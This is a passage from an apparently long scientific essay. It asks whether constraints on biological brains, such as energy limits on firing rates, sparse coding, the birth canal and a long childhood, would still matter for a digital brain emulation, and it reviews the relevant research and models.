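The females may save energy elsewhere, for instance by suppressing reproduction. But a significant result in one sex and a non-significant one in the other don't establish that the sexes differ. The study had too few animals to compare the effects directly, and it reused the earlier imaging data for the males. The female data clearly favoured no effect over some effect on only three of ten measures, so the same trade-off may have occurred in the females' cortex on a smaller scale.

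### Changing the parameter itself

Starved fruit flies shut down the neural pathways they need for long-term memory. In experiments that Padamsey and colleagues cite, researchers switched these pathways back on in starving flies. The flies could form memories again, but fewer of them survived. The lower survival supports the premise that the pathways use energy a starving fly needs, and the return of memory shows that the rest of the brain could still use them. A fly brain running on a computer would keep the memory benefit without the lower survival.

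However, the researchers were restoring something that well-fed flies already have, so the fly brain had evolved to work with it. Pushing a parameter beyond its normal range is riskier. The "Doogie" mice, for example, were more sensitive to pain.

Side effects can also make a change look more harmful in an animal than it would be in an emulation. Leptin, for example, might act on the cortex directly, through the hypothalamus or by altering other hormones. If extra leptin harmed a well-fed mouse, the harm might be unrelated to visual precision. A short experiment can also miss a slow deterioration, or a recovery that takes weeks of learning.

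### Deleting the constraint in a simulation

In a simulation, researchers can remove a cost completely and then optimise the whole system again, as they do when they train artificial networks with and without a cost. This shows what an unconstrained design could achieve. In work that Młynarski reviews, model neurons that encoded natural images under different limits on their connections developed different kinds of receptive field, the pattern of light to which a neuron responds. Some resembled those of the visual cortex, and others resembled the centre-and-surround pattern of the retina. An unconstrained brain might therefore differ from ours in kind, in ways that changing one parameter of an existing brain would not produce.

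To predict the effect of an edit, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Padamsey and colleagues did this with a model neuron to find out why tuning had broadened. The variability of the neuron's voltage rose by 16 per cent when they raised only its electrical resistance, by 39 per cent when they shifted only its resting voltage, and by 62 per cent when they did both. Changing these properties separately would be very hard in a living mouse.

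But the model contained only the parts its builders put in. If some other circuit relies on the old resting voltage, a model of a single neuron can't show the damage from changing it. An accurate emulation would include that circuit whether or not anyone knew about it, which is a strong reason to run the trials on altered copies that Bostrom and Sotala propose.

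## Sparse firing: saving energy or better computation

At any moment, most neurons in the human cortex are silent or nearly so. This sparse firing saves energy, and if that were its only benefit, an engineer building a digital brain might reasonably raise the firing rate. But sparse activity also helps a network keep its memories distinct, so it might have evolved even if food had been unlimited.

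"Sparse" has several meanings in neuroscience. It can mean that a population of neurons has a low mean firing rate, measured in spikes per neuron per second. It can also mean that only a few neurons in the population respond to each stimulus, or that each neuron responds to only a few of many stimuli. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) calls these last two population sparseness and lifetime sparseness. If 1,000 neurons all fire steadily once a second, the mean rate is low, but every neuron is active. If ten of them fire 100 times a second and the rest stay silent, the mean rate is the same, but the population is very sparse. If the same ten fire this way whatever the animal smells, the animal can't use their activity to tell smells apart.

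Energy use depends mainly on the total number of spikes, but confusion between memories depends on which neurons fire. An engineer could therefore raise the mean firing rate without activating more neurons.

### The energy cost of a spike

*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimates how many spikes the energy supply of the human cortex can support. Lennie scaled up David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's 2001 energy budget for the rat to account for human neurons' longer fibres and greater number of synapses. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. About 52 per cent of this energy goes to the currents that the spike sets off in receiving cells, and 33 per cent to carrying the spike along the axon.

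The cortex makes about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> ATP molecules a minute from glucose. Roughly half of them power the sodium and potassium pumps. Maintaining the cells' resting voltage uses 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> of these molecules a minute, which leaves about 0.39 × 10<sup>21</sup> for spikes. That is enough for the cortex's 19 billion neurons to average 0.16 spikes per second each, or one spike every six seconds. Lennie counts ten spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal. If all other neurons were silent, 1 neuron in 312 could signal that strongly at any one time.

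The estimate is sensitive to error because the energy left for spikes is the difference between two large numbers. The sustainable rate falls to 0.02 spikes per second if the pumps use 40 per cent of the ATP instead of 50, and rises to 0.30 if they use 60. When Lennie set several uncertain values to favour a high rate, he got 0.94 spikes per second, which would let about 1 neuron in 53 signal strongly. Activity is also uneven across the cortex, and he thought that between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons might be working in visual cortex that is responding to a rich scene.

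Later work lowered the estimated energy use of a spike. A spike wastes energy when sodium flows in at the same time as potassium flows out. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed the large overlap found in the squid's giant axon, where about four times as much sodium enters as the spike needs. But *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* (Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues, 2010) reports a ratio of only 1.3 for one type of axon in the mammalian hippocampus, and models of several other mammalian neurons also came close to the minimum. If every human cortical neuron were as efficient as that axon, Lennie's estimate of the energy per spike would fall to about 1.8 billion ATP molecules, and the sustainable rate would rise to about 0.22 spikes per second.

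The share of energy available for spikes matters more. Lennie's calculation gives them 13 per cent of the cortex's energy. *The restless brain* cites estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of the brain's energy supports signalling that spikes generate, though it advises caution about them. If that share held for the cortex, it would support 0.7 to 1 spike per second per neuron, using Lennie's original estimate of the energy each spike uses.

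Even the highest of these rates is low. Raising the mean rate tenfold from Lennie's estimate would more than double the energy use of the cortex. At 13 spikes per second, the cortex would need more energy than the whole body normally uses. This strongly supports the premise that energy use constrained firing, at least by setting an upper limit on the mean rate. It doesn't show that the rate would have been higher if energy had been plentiful.

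### Why scarce energy favours few active neurons

Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, asked what fraction of neurons should be active if the aim is to represent as much information as possible per unit of energy. In the simplest case, each neuron is either active, with probability *p*, or silent. The information it can carry, in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

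This is highest, at one bit, when *p* is one half, because the neuron's state is then hardest to guess. If a silent neuron uses one unit of energy and an active one uses *r* units, the average energy use is

*E*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) + *rp*.

The ratio *H*/*E* peaks where a small increase in *p* raises both by the same proportion, which means that *H*′*E* = *HE*′. Here *H*′ is log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *p*)/*p*) and *E*′ is *r* − 1. After substitution most terms cancel, leaving log<sub>2</sub> *p* = *r* log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*), or

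*p* = (1 − *p*)<sup>*r*</sup>.

| Energy of an active neuron (*r*) | Best fraction active (*p*) | Bits per neuron | Energy per neuron | Bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

By Lennie's figures, a neuron that sends a strong signal uses more than 100 times as much energy as it needs to maintain its resting voltage, so neurons convey the most information per unit of energy when about 3 per cent of them are active at once. A similar model by Attwell and Laughlin gives 1 to 4 per cent. If an active neuron uses 100 times as much energy as a resting one, raising the active share from 3.3 to 50 per cent gives nearly five times as much information but uses almost twelve times as much energy.

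If energy didn't matter, half the neurons should be active. Neurons that signal with graded firing rates follow a similar rule. According to *Efficient Neural Codes*, their best code with unlimited energy is histogram equalisation, in which a neuron uses every part of its range equally often. On this reasoning, a digital brain should fire far more densely than a living one.

But moving to a computer doesn't by itself bring *r* down to 1. In the simulation described earlier, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, a spike reaches about 1,160 synapses. If each synapse needs one memory read per spike and updating a neuron takes one read every millisecond, then over 200 milliseconds a silent neuron needs 200 reads and one that fires ten times needs about 11,800. That makes *r* about 59, and the best fraction is still only 5 per cent. Chips built to imitate neurons have the same problem.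 *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* estimates that raising the spike rate 100-fold raises power use at least 100-fold. Unlike a biological brain, though, a digital one can be run to maximise information instead of information per joule, if its operator has enough money.

Brains, like computers, may use most of their energy to send signals. According to a journal commentary reposted as Vocal's *brain power*, Levy and Victoria Calvert found that communication uses vastly more energy than computation in the mammalian brain. In 2021, they estimated that it uses 35 times as much in the human cortex. The factor depends on what counts as communication. For example, the currents in receiving cells, which make up half of Lennie's estimate of the energy used by a spike, could count as the end of a message or the start of a calculation. But if Levy and Calvert are roughly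 right, a brain saves the most energy by sending fewer spikes, since calculations within a neuron use much less.

Levy and Baxter's result that half the neurons should fire applies only to neurons without noise, and Treves and Panzeri (1999) doubt that the best code without noise has any particular value once noise is present. *H* also measures only how many patterns of activity a population could produce, while a brain must also store those patterns and tell them apart later.

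### What sparse activity does for memory

Fruit flies learn about smells in a part of the brain called the mushroom body. About 2,000 neurons there, the Kenyon cells, receive odour signals from a much smaller set of input channels. When a fly smells an odour and gets an electric shock, dopamine weakens the synapses through which the active Kenyon cells encourage approach, so the fly later avoids the odour. The fly will also avoid another odour that activates many of the same cells.

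In one set of experiments that Parnas and colleagues describe, an odour activated on average 59 per cent of the input neurons but only 6 per cent of the Kenyon cells. At 6 per cent, an odour activates 120 Kenyon cells, and an unrelated odour would share about 7 of them by chance. If each odour activated 59 per cent of them instead, the two would share about 700 out of 1,180. Spreading signals over many more cells also makes it easier to separate groups of similar odours, because patterns that overlap across a few neurons may be separable across many.

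The advantage can be calculated for a simple memory network that David Willshaw and colleagues proposed in 1969. It stores pairs of patterns, each with *k* active units out of *n*, by switching on the synapses between units that are active together. After *M* pairs, the fraction of synapses switched on is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *k*²/*n*²)<sup>*M*</sup>.

To recall a pattern, the network activates its partner, and an output unit fires if all *k* of the synapses from active inputs are on. A unit that should stay silent fires by accident with probability of about *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. If we accept one such error per recall, *nq*<sup>*k*</sup> = 1. With half the synapses switched on, this gives

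*k* = log<sub>2</sub> *n* and *M* ≈ 0.69(*n*/*k*)².

According to *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026), Günther Palm showed in 1980 that storage capacity is greatest when about log<sub>2</sub> *n* units are active. The table uses the same error limit for a network with 1,000 units on each side.

| Active units | Pairs stored | Total information in the stored outputs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
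| 10 | 7,000 | 540,000 |
| 100 | 270 | 130,000 |
| 500 | 15 | 15,000 |

A pattern with half its units active contains more information than a sparse one, but the network can store so few of these patterns that it holds much less information in total. The calculation does not include energy use, so the result would be the same with unlimited energy.

The formula holds for random patterns, synapses that are either on or off, and a fixed threshold. It is a poor guide to the exact level of activity in a brain. For 2,000 Kenyon cells it gives an optimum of 11 active cells, whereas flies use 100 to 200. Real odours resemble one another, and a fly benefits from treating two encounters with the same fruit as the same smell even if its neurons respond a little differently each time. Very sparse codes make this harder, and a code with one cell per odour would lose an odour whenever its cell failed.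 Ramos and colleagues compared four ways of turning images into sparse codes and found a related trade-off, in which the methods that best preserved the similarities between images were further from the ideal random code.

Moderate sparseness may also be best for discrimination alone. *Optimality of sparse olfactory representations is not affected by network plasticity*, a modelling study of insects, found that odours were easiest to separate at an intermediate level of sparseness. Cells that respond to an odour only some of the time may also help to distinguish very similar odours, according to *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice*.

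### Making a fly's odour code denser

Each half of a fly's brain has one anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron, which collects signals from the Kenyon cells and inhibits them in return. *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination* (Lin, Bygrave and colleagues, 2014) used this neuron to test whether sparse activity improves memory. The flies carried a heat-sensitive protein that stops the APL neuron from releasing its chemical signal at 32°C but not at 21°C. At 32°C, more Kenyon cells responded to most odours, and the responses to different odours became more alike.

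The genetic method switched on the protein at random in neither, one or both of a fly's APL neurons, so the researchers tested 694 flies individually and dissected each one afterwards to see how many of these neurons contained the protein. Each fly chose between two odours, received shocks while smelling one of them, and chose again five minutes later. The similar odours were mixtures of the same two chemicals, in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4. For the dissimilar pair, the researchers replaced the 1:4 mixture with a chemical that activates few of the fly's smell receptors.

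Flies with both APL neurons blocked were worse than controls at learning to tell the similar mixtures apart. They did as well as controls on the dissimilar pair, so they could still learn, smell and avoid shocks. The Kenyon cell patterns for that dissimilar pair had also stayed distinct when APL was blocked, so the experiment closely links the loss of discrimination to overlap between the patterns.

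But blocking APL does more than increase the number of active cells. In *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity*, Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021) found that APL also evens out the strength of responses in the Kenyon cells' input branches. Two odours that drove the incoming neurons to different degrees produced similar average responses in these branches, but not when the researchers silenced APL. Losing this adjustment could explain some of the difficulty in Lin and colleagues' flies. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusive test would require activating chosen sets of Kenyon cells directly, which was not possible at the time.

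Lin and colleagues changed neural activity in adult flies only briefly, so perhaps the rest of the brain hadn't adjusted. Evidence from development suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Parnas and colleagues describe flies whose Kenyon cells had extra inputs and were more active. These flies were worse at telling similar odours apart, even though their circuits had some opportunity to compensate.

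Saumweber, Rohwedder and colleagues (2018), in *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons*, silenced APL in fly larvae and trained them to associate an odour with sugar. The larvae learned less well, although their untrained liking for the odour and for sugar was unchanged. Strongly activating APL, which should silence Kenyon cells, abolished learning when done during training and weakened performance when done during the test. The impairment from silencing APL is harder to explain by overlap, because the larvae had only one odour to learn. The researchers suggest that a sparse code helps to separate the odour from its background, which is plausible, but they did not test this by varying the background.

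Some researchers had earlier found that flies learned better when APL's inhibition was partly reduced by interfering with its production of the inhibitory chemical GABA. When Lin and colleagues repeated the treatment, Kenyon cells responded slightly more strongly but the code stayed just as sparse. They suggest that stronger responses make a memory easier to retrieve as long as the patterns remain distinct. But the same treatment can prevent flies from learning that the punished odour has become safe and the other one dangerous, perhaps because the original memory is too strong.

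### Which tasks let artificial networks stay sparse

Artificial networks show how much activity a task requires without the influence of food or evolution. *The Sparsity Ceiling* (Wang, 2026) trained networks of simplified spiking neurons and penalised them for firing above or below a target rate. An image-recognition network reached a target of 5 per cent without losing accuracy. A recurrent network, which carries information forward in its own activity, learned to predict text one character at a time, but with a target of 10 per cent its firing fell only from 63 to 50 per cent. A transformer, which stores its past inputs separately and looks them up, reduced its firing to 2 per cent on the same task and predicted almost as well as before.

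Wang explains the difference by the number of situations a network must distinguish. If it has *N* neurons, must tell apart *M* memory contents, and communicates only by spikes, the fraction active at a time must satisfy

*H*(*p*) ≥ log<sub>2</sub>(*M*)/*N*,

for *p* up to one half. In tests where networks had to copy a sequence, longer sequences required more firing, and wider networks could manage with less. Sorting inputs into more categories also required more firing, even though that task involved no memory.

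This limit doesn't explain why the text network stayed near 50 per cent. By the formula, 500 neurons at 10 per cent activity could distinguish about 2<sup>234</sup> states, so the training method may have failed to find a sparser solution. The human cortex is also highly recurrent and handles language with far less activity. It has billions of neurons and can hold information in synapses and cell voltages as well as in spikes. Wang's results suggest that a digital brain with very many neurons would need dense firing less than a small one would.

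### Raising the rates of an existing brain

An emulated brain has synapses and thresholds that developed at low firing rates. Suppose an engineer makes every neuron 20 per cent more responsive. If each spike leads to *g* further spikes on average, a spike from outside the network produces 1/(1 − *g*) spikes in all. If *g* was 0.8, it rises to 0.96, and the total rises from 5 to 25. If *g* reaches 1 or more, activity grows until something stops it, as in a seizure. Inhibition would resist such growth in a real cortex, but its strength is also suited to low firing rates.

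Learning could go wrong even if activity stayed stable. Many synapses strengthen when the neurons on either side fire at nearly the same time. Two unrelated neurons that each fire 0.16 times a second will fire within 10 milliseconds of each other about twice an hour by chance. At 1.6 spikes a second, they will do so about 180 times an hour, because chance coincidences rise with the square of the rate. A learning rule that worked well at the lower rate would then strengthen many meaningless connections and could gradually overwrite what the person knew.

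Living circuits partly compensate for changes in activity, as the mouse cortex did when it kept its firing rate steady during food shortage. These adaptations can work against each other. In *Conflicting adaptations in an inhibitory feedback circuit*, researchers kept flies' Kenyon cells active for a day. The cells became less excitable, but APL's inhibition of them also weakened, so most types of Kenyon cell responded to odours about as strongly as before. Parnas and colleagues report that Kenyon cells do not compensate for a complete loss of inhibition. An emulation that reproduced these mechanisms might partly cancel the engineer's change and cause others that the engineer had not planned.

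One safer approach would be to have the neurons that are already active send more spikes, each with a proportionally weaker effect. Ten spikes with a tenth of the effect deliver the same average input as one full-strength spike, but more smoothly, and they don't change which neurons are active. The learning rule would also need adjusting, as would the synapses, because their reliability depends on how often spikes arrive. The flies with slightly stronger Kenyon cell responses give some reason to expect a benefit, but only for one kind of memory.

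An emulation could also let more regions of the cortex work at once while each keeps its sparse code. Lennie calculates that if 3 per cent of neurons signal strongly in active regions, less than a tenth of the cortex can be active at a time. He suggests that attention partly serves to allocate this limited energy. With ample electricity, an emulation might then attend to more things at once. But attention may also keep competing actions and irrelevant memories from interfering with one another, and an emulation would still need that. Energy measurements leave open how much energy limits attention. *The restless brain* reports that a demanding task often adds less than 5 per cent to the brain's energy use, which could mean that the brain has little energy to spare or that most tasks need little more.

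## The birth canal and the size of the newborn brain

According to a well-known hypothesis, the birth canal limited how large the human brain could be. But the canal limits the size of a baby's head, and a human brain does about three-quarters of its growing after birth. So although an emulation wouldn't face this limit, a bigger brain may not be one of the safer improvements to make.

### Washburn's dilemma

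In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn wrote of an *obstetrical dilemma*, a conflict between walking and giving birth. His argument has three steps:

1. Walking upright favours a small, compact pelvis.
2. Babies with large brains need a wide birth canal.
3. Mothers therefore give birth early, while the baby's head still fits, and the baby is helpless.

A conflict between pelvis and head would make birth difficult, but not necessarily early. Babies might also be immature for reasons unrelated to the pelvis. Washburn wrote that delivery came "at a much earlier stage of development". Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, point out that he didn't specify what he meant. Readers have taken him to mean either a shorter pregnancy or a less mature baby.

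### How tightly the head fits

Human birth is dangerous. *Humans are not unique*, a review of birth in mammals, cites an estimate of 223 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in 2020. Xu and colleagues estimate that labour is obstructed in about 16 per cent of deliveries.

A human newborn's head fits more tightly through its mother's pelvis than any other ape's, but the fit is even tighter in several monkeys and bushbabies. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026) found this in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* by measuring the pelves of 130 females from 29 species and comparing them with the heads of newborns. Anthropologists had long believed that other primates had plenty of room, but earlier comparisons relied on a front-to-back distance that matters in human births and exaggerates the space in other primates. In squirrel monkeys, the newborn's head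 is 1.92 times the size of the opening. Birth is possible partly because the mother's hip bones separate during labour, which can double the opening's area. A woman's pelvis hardly opens during labour, and the joint at the front widens by only about 3 millimetres, as Frémondière, Thollon and colleagues note in *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern* (2022).

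A tight fit can therefore occur without upright walking. In humans, though, it comes from the combination Washburn described. We have an unusually large newborn head and an unusually small opening for an ape of our size.

One might expect natural selection to have widened the canal until obstruction disappeared. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, explain why it may not have done so. The disadvantages of a wide canal increase gradually, whereas a canal that is slightly too narrow can kill both mother and child. Suppose that the room to spare varies between births with a standard deviation of one unit. Each unit of spare room reduces a mother's reproductive success by a fraction *s*, and a birth with no room to spare fails completely. Average success is then highest when the mean room to spare, *m*, satisfies

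φ(*m*) = *s*Φ(*m*),

where φ(*m*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *m*, and Φ(*m*) is the proportion of births in which the head fits.

| Disadvantage per unit of spare room (*s*) | Best mean room to spare (*m*) | Births that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.45 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 2.05 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.69 | 4.6% |

Even a slight disadvantage to having a wide birth canal is enough for some births to remain obstructed. Grunstra and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation rests on a model, not direct observation. If it is right, the average canal width is a compromise, and the next step is to establish what disadvantage a wider canal has.

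### What keeps the canal narrow

Washburn argued that walking limits how wide the pelvis can be. Whenever one foot leaves the ground, muscles on the side of the hip, called abductors, keep the pelvis from dropping. The further apart the hip joints are, the harder these muscles should have to pull.

Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015), in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, found that people with wider pelvises did not use more energy to move. Grunstra and colleagues object that the sample was small and consisted of recreational runners, a group unlikely to include anyone whose pelvis is badly suited to running. They also cite a reanalysis of the same data that found a weak increase in energy use among women with wider hips.

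A simulation suggests how the mechanical argument and the measurements could both be right. In *Did energy costs of walking limit the evolution of a larger human birth canal?*, Stansfield, Egner and colleagues (2026) varied the width of a model pelvis by 20 per cent in either direction. The abductors' energy use changed by about 10 per cent, but the whole body's changed by only 1 per cent, because other muscles compensated. Leg length had 2.5 times as much effect as pelvic width. In *Testing the limits*, Gildee and Kramer (2026) moved the hip joints of ten modelled adults up to 40 per cent further apart while keeping their gait fixed. Total muscle energy stayed within the normal range of differences between people. This is a lenient test, because natural selection can act on an average difference much smaller than the spread between individuals.

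In *Rethinking the obstetrical dilemma* (2026), Stansfield told the University of Vienna that hip abductors that work harder could tire sooner over the long distances our ancestors travelled. This would support a version of the first step in Washburn's argument, but the simulation estimated energy use and muscle activity, so researchers still have to show that wider hips reduce endurance.

Barbara Fischer and Katya Stansfield defend the main alternative, the *pelvic floor hypothesis*, in a 2026 paper, which their institute outlines in KLI's *New Publication* (2026). In an upright body, the abdominal organs press down on a sheet of muscle across the bottom of the pelvis. A larger pelvic opening leaves the organs with less support, so they are more likely to slip down (prolapse) and urine is more likely to leak. In other primates, according to *Humans as inverted bats*, these muscles evolved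 mainly to move the tail. A thicker sheet would hold more weight but be harder to stretch during birth, as the Natural History Museum Vienna explains in *Trade-offs in the pelvic floor contribute to the evolution of difficult childbirth*.

Xu and colleagues compared these explanations in a single population. They trained a program on 293 hand-marked X-ray images and used it to measure pelves in the UK Biobank, a large health study. In 31,115 scans they found 180 places in the genome associated with pelvic proportions, and estimated that common genetic differences account for 32 to 48 per cent of the variation. The table shows how some health outcomes vary with the width of the canal's inlet and with the subpubic angle, which the bones form at the front of the pelvis. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in people with larger canals.

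| Outcome | Measurement | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Faster walking pace (self-reported) | Subpubic angle | 0.92 |
| Back pain | Subpubic angle | 0.87 |
| Knee osteoarthritis | Subpubic angle | 0.83 |
| Hip osteoarthritis | Subpubic angle | 1.27 |
| Genital prolapse | Inlet width | 1.21 |
| Incontinence | Inlet width | 1.14 (borderline) |

People with larger canals walked a little more slowly and had more hip trouble, but less trouble with their backs and knees, so the evidence on walking is mixed. In about 200,000 other women, genetic scores for a wider inlet also predicted slightly higher odds of both prolapse (odds ratio 1.04) and incontinence (1.03), which are pelvic floor disorders. Prolapse usually follows a first birth, so it would have affected reproduction mainly by preventing later births.

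The same data support Washburn's second step. Women with genes for narrower canals had more emergency caesareans. In Finnish records, these genes were associated with labour obstructed by the mother's pelvis but not with labour obstructed by the baby's position, which shouldn't depend on the pelvis.

Fossil evidence also suggests that the pelvic floor, rather than walking, limits the size of the birth canal. In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a nearly complete pelvis of a young Neanderthal woman. The regions that matter for birth closely resemble those of modern women, while those that matter for walking differ. Modern women have larger birth canals than men, but their hip joints are no farther apart relative to pelvic size, partly because the heads of their thigh bones are smaller. A larger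 canal therefore need not push the joints farther apart, which would make the hip abductors work harder. The comparison includes only two Neanderthal women, and researchers have to infer the strength of the pelvic floor from bone.

### Are human babies early?

The usual evidence that humans are born early is the small size of the newborn's brain relative to the adult's. It is slightly less than 25 per cent of adult size, compared with 35 to 40 per cent in chimpanzees, according to Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*. They compared 140 species of placental mammals and found that the human percentage is low because the adult brain is large, not because the newborn brain is small. The average newborn brain in Frémondière and colleagues' human simulation weighs 368 grams, about as much as an adult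 chimpanzee's brain.

Human pregnancy isn't unusually short either. It has probably become slightly longer since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, though researchers disagree about whether it is short for a primate of our size. Human newborns weigh about 6 per cent as much as their mothers, compared with 4 per cent in chimpanzees and 2 per cent in gorillas. Xu and colleagues found no association between the length of pregnancy and any pelvic measurement.

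Human babies are born at a slightly earlier stage of brain development than great apes. Gómez-Robles and colleagues used an existing timetable of brain development, built from 18 mammals, on which 0 marks the earliest event and 1 the latest. Humans reach 0.695 by birth, and the great apes reach 0.728 to 0.756. A human pregnancy would have to last 10.7 months for the newborn to reach the apes' stage, far less than the 21 months that writers often quote. Of 215 events in brain development, only 13 moved from before birth to after it during human evolution. Nearly all of them are the beginnings of myelination, in which a fatty covering forms around axons and speeds up their signals.

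Human babies are also not especially helpless for mammals. Many rodents and carnivores are born in litters, naked and with their eyes closed, and their brains average about 25 per cent of adult size at birth. Biologists call such species *altricial*, and species whose young can soon see, hear and move about *precocial*. Human babies have open eyes and ears but can't move about, so they fit neither description neatly. In the first month, captive chimpanzees differed from human babies in muscle tone but not in the other 24 traits on a standard newborn assessment. Chimpanzees go on to sit, stand and climb at a younger age than humans, so much of what looks like immaturity in a human baby may be a lack of strength.

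The best evidence on the other side comes from australopithecines, early members of the human lineage that walked upright but had adult brains of only 420 to 459 cubic centimetres. Frémondière and colleagues simulated birth through seven reconstructions of three fossil pelves. A newborn with a brain of about 180 grams, typical for a primate with that adult brain size, got stuck in all seven. A newborn with a 145-gram brain fit between the bones in six, but without enough room for soft tissue. With a 110-gram brain, about a quarter of the adult size, five of the seven births succeeded. If newborn brains were already that small, the later evolutionary increase in adult brain size can't fully explain the human ratio of newborn to adult brain size. But the result depends on small margins. The researchers estimated that soft tissue needed at least 7 millimetres, and in one fossil the 145-gram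 head left about 6.

### The mother's energy as a rival limit

In 2012 the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed the *metabolic-ceiling hypothesis*, that pregnancy ends when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can supply. Scientific American reported their estimate that a baby whose brain was 40 per cent of adult size would need a pelvic inlet only 3 centimetres wider on average, which some women already have. They concluded that something other than the pelvis must be keeping newborns small. The fetus needs more energy every week, but a person can sustain only a limited multiple of the basal metabolic rate, the rate at which the body uses energy at complete rest. Dunsworth and colleagues put the limit in pregnancy at about 2.1 times the mother's pre-pregnancy basal rate.

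That figure came from a study of 12 women. *Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023) combined 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries. On average, energy use kept rising until birth instead of levelling off. It exceeded 2.1 times the basal rate in four of the studies, including one in which 63 American women averaged 2.19. The large differences between studies did not correspond to differences in when the women gave birth. Cordey and colleagues also calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms for its needs to reach the supposed ceiling at 40 weeks.

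This is strong evidence against a ceiling at 2.1, though the studies used different methods and two had no measurements from before pregnancy. Energy could still influence the timing of birth in other ways. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* points out that twins are born earlier and smaller than single babies, and triplets earlier and smaller still, long before any of them would be too big for the canal. Crowding in the womb might also explain this pattern. In *Scientists Debate Why Childbirth Is So Brutal*, Nicole Webb, one of Cordey's co-authors, told Discover that the pelvis and the mother's energy are both important.

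### From the newborn's head to the adult brain

Whatever limited the size of the newborn's head did not necessarily limit the adult brain, because the brain keeps growing after birth. Chimpanzee brains grow to 2.5 to 2.9 times their newborn size, and human brains to slightly more than 4 times. Evolution could have made the adult human brain 20 per cent larger either by enlarging the newborn brain by 20 per cent or by increasing its growth from about 4 times its newborn size to 4.8 times. The birth canal restricts only the first option, and most of the enlargement of the human brain seems to have come from growth after birth.

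The canal could therefore have limited adult brain size only if something also limited growth after birth. Scarce food and the dangers of a longer childhood probably did, but those limits would explain adult brain size at least as well as the canal does. Xu and colleagues did find a direct link, in that genes for a wide inlet tend to go with genes for a wide adult head. But the genetic correlation is only 0.22, so about 5 per cent of the genetic variation is shared, and genes that broaden the whole skeleton could produce the correlation.

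The birth canal may have affected the number of neurons more than the volume of the adult brain. Most neurons in the cortex form before birth, and later growth mainly adds branches, synapses and myelin. Measurements of heads and pelves can't settle the question, because they don't show how many more neurons a slightly larger newborn head would have contained.

The evidence on obstructed labour supports the premise that a larger head makes birth more dangerous, which Bostrom and colleagues need for their proposal to increase brain growth in the womb. It doesn't show that adults would have evolved larger brains if the birth canal hadn't limited head size at birth, and it has no bearing on whether a larger brain would serve a person better.

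Removing the limit set by the birth canal matters even less for the emulation of an adult. The person was born long ago, and the copied data contain no setting for head size that an engineer could simply increase. An engineer who added neurons would still have to work out how to connect them.

The birth canal would matter more to someone who simulated a brain's development from before birth. They could let the head grow larger, or keep the brain in a simulated womb until it reached the stage at which apes are born. With the extra weeks, myelination in several regions would start before birth instead of after it. Myelination responds to neural activity, and it would then begin without the sights and sounds that now accompany it. Gómez-Robles and colleagues suggest that starting after birth may contribute to the human brain's capacity to be shaped by experience, but they say more data are needed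 to tell whether such a small shift has had a large effect.

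## Whether a long childhood is a by-product or a period for learning

Human children depend on adults for an unusually long time. Gopnik notes in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020) that chimpanzees gather as much food as they eat by about age 7, while people take at least 15 years, even in foraging societies. If the extra years are needed only to grow a large brain on limited food, someone who grew an emulation from an infant's brain could skip most of them. But if children need that time to learn, skipping it would produce a less capable adult.

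"Slow development" can mean helplessness at birth, slow growth of the body or slow maturation of the brain. Helplessness at birth mostly concerns movement and strength. Parts of development can also change pace separately. According to *The tempo of human childhood*, orangutans get their first permanent molar at 4 and nurse until after 7, while humans stop nursing at 2 or 3 and get the same tooth at about 6. Weaning became earlier during human evolution while tooth development stayed slow, so the explanation for a slow body may not apply to a slow brain.

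### Energy and the slow body

*Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combined existing PET scans with MRI scans to calculate how much glucose the brain uses at each age from birth to adulthood. PET scans measure how quickly tissue takes up glucose.

| Brain's share of the body's energy | At birth | At its childhood peak |
|---|---|---|
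| Energy used at rest, males | 52.5% | 66.3% |
| Energy used at rest, females | 59.8% | 65.0% |
| Total daily needs, males | 35.4% | 43.3% |
| Total daily needs, females | 38.7% | 43.8% |

The brain's share of the body's energy use peaks in childhood, although the brain is largest relative to the body at birth. Children grow most slowly at about age 4, when this share is highest, according to Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014). As the share then falls, growth speeds up until puberty. Kuzawa and colleagues conclude that the body grows slowly to leave enough energy for the brain.

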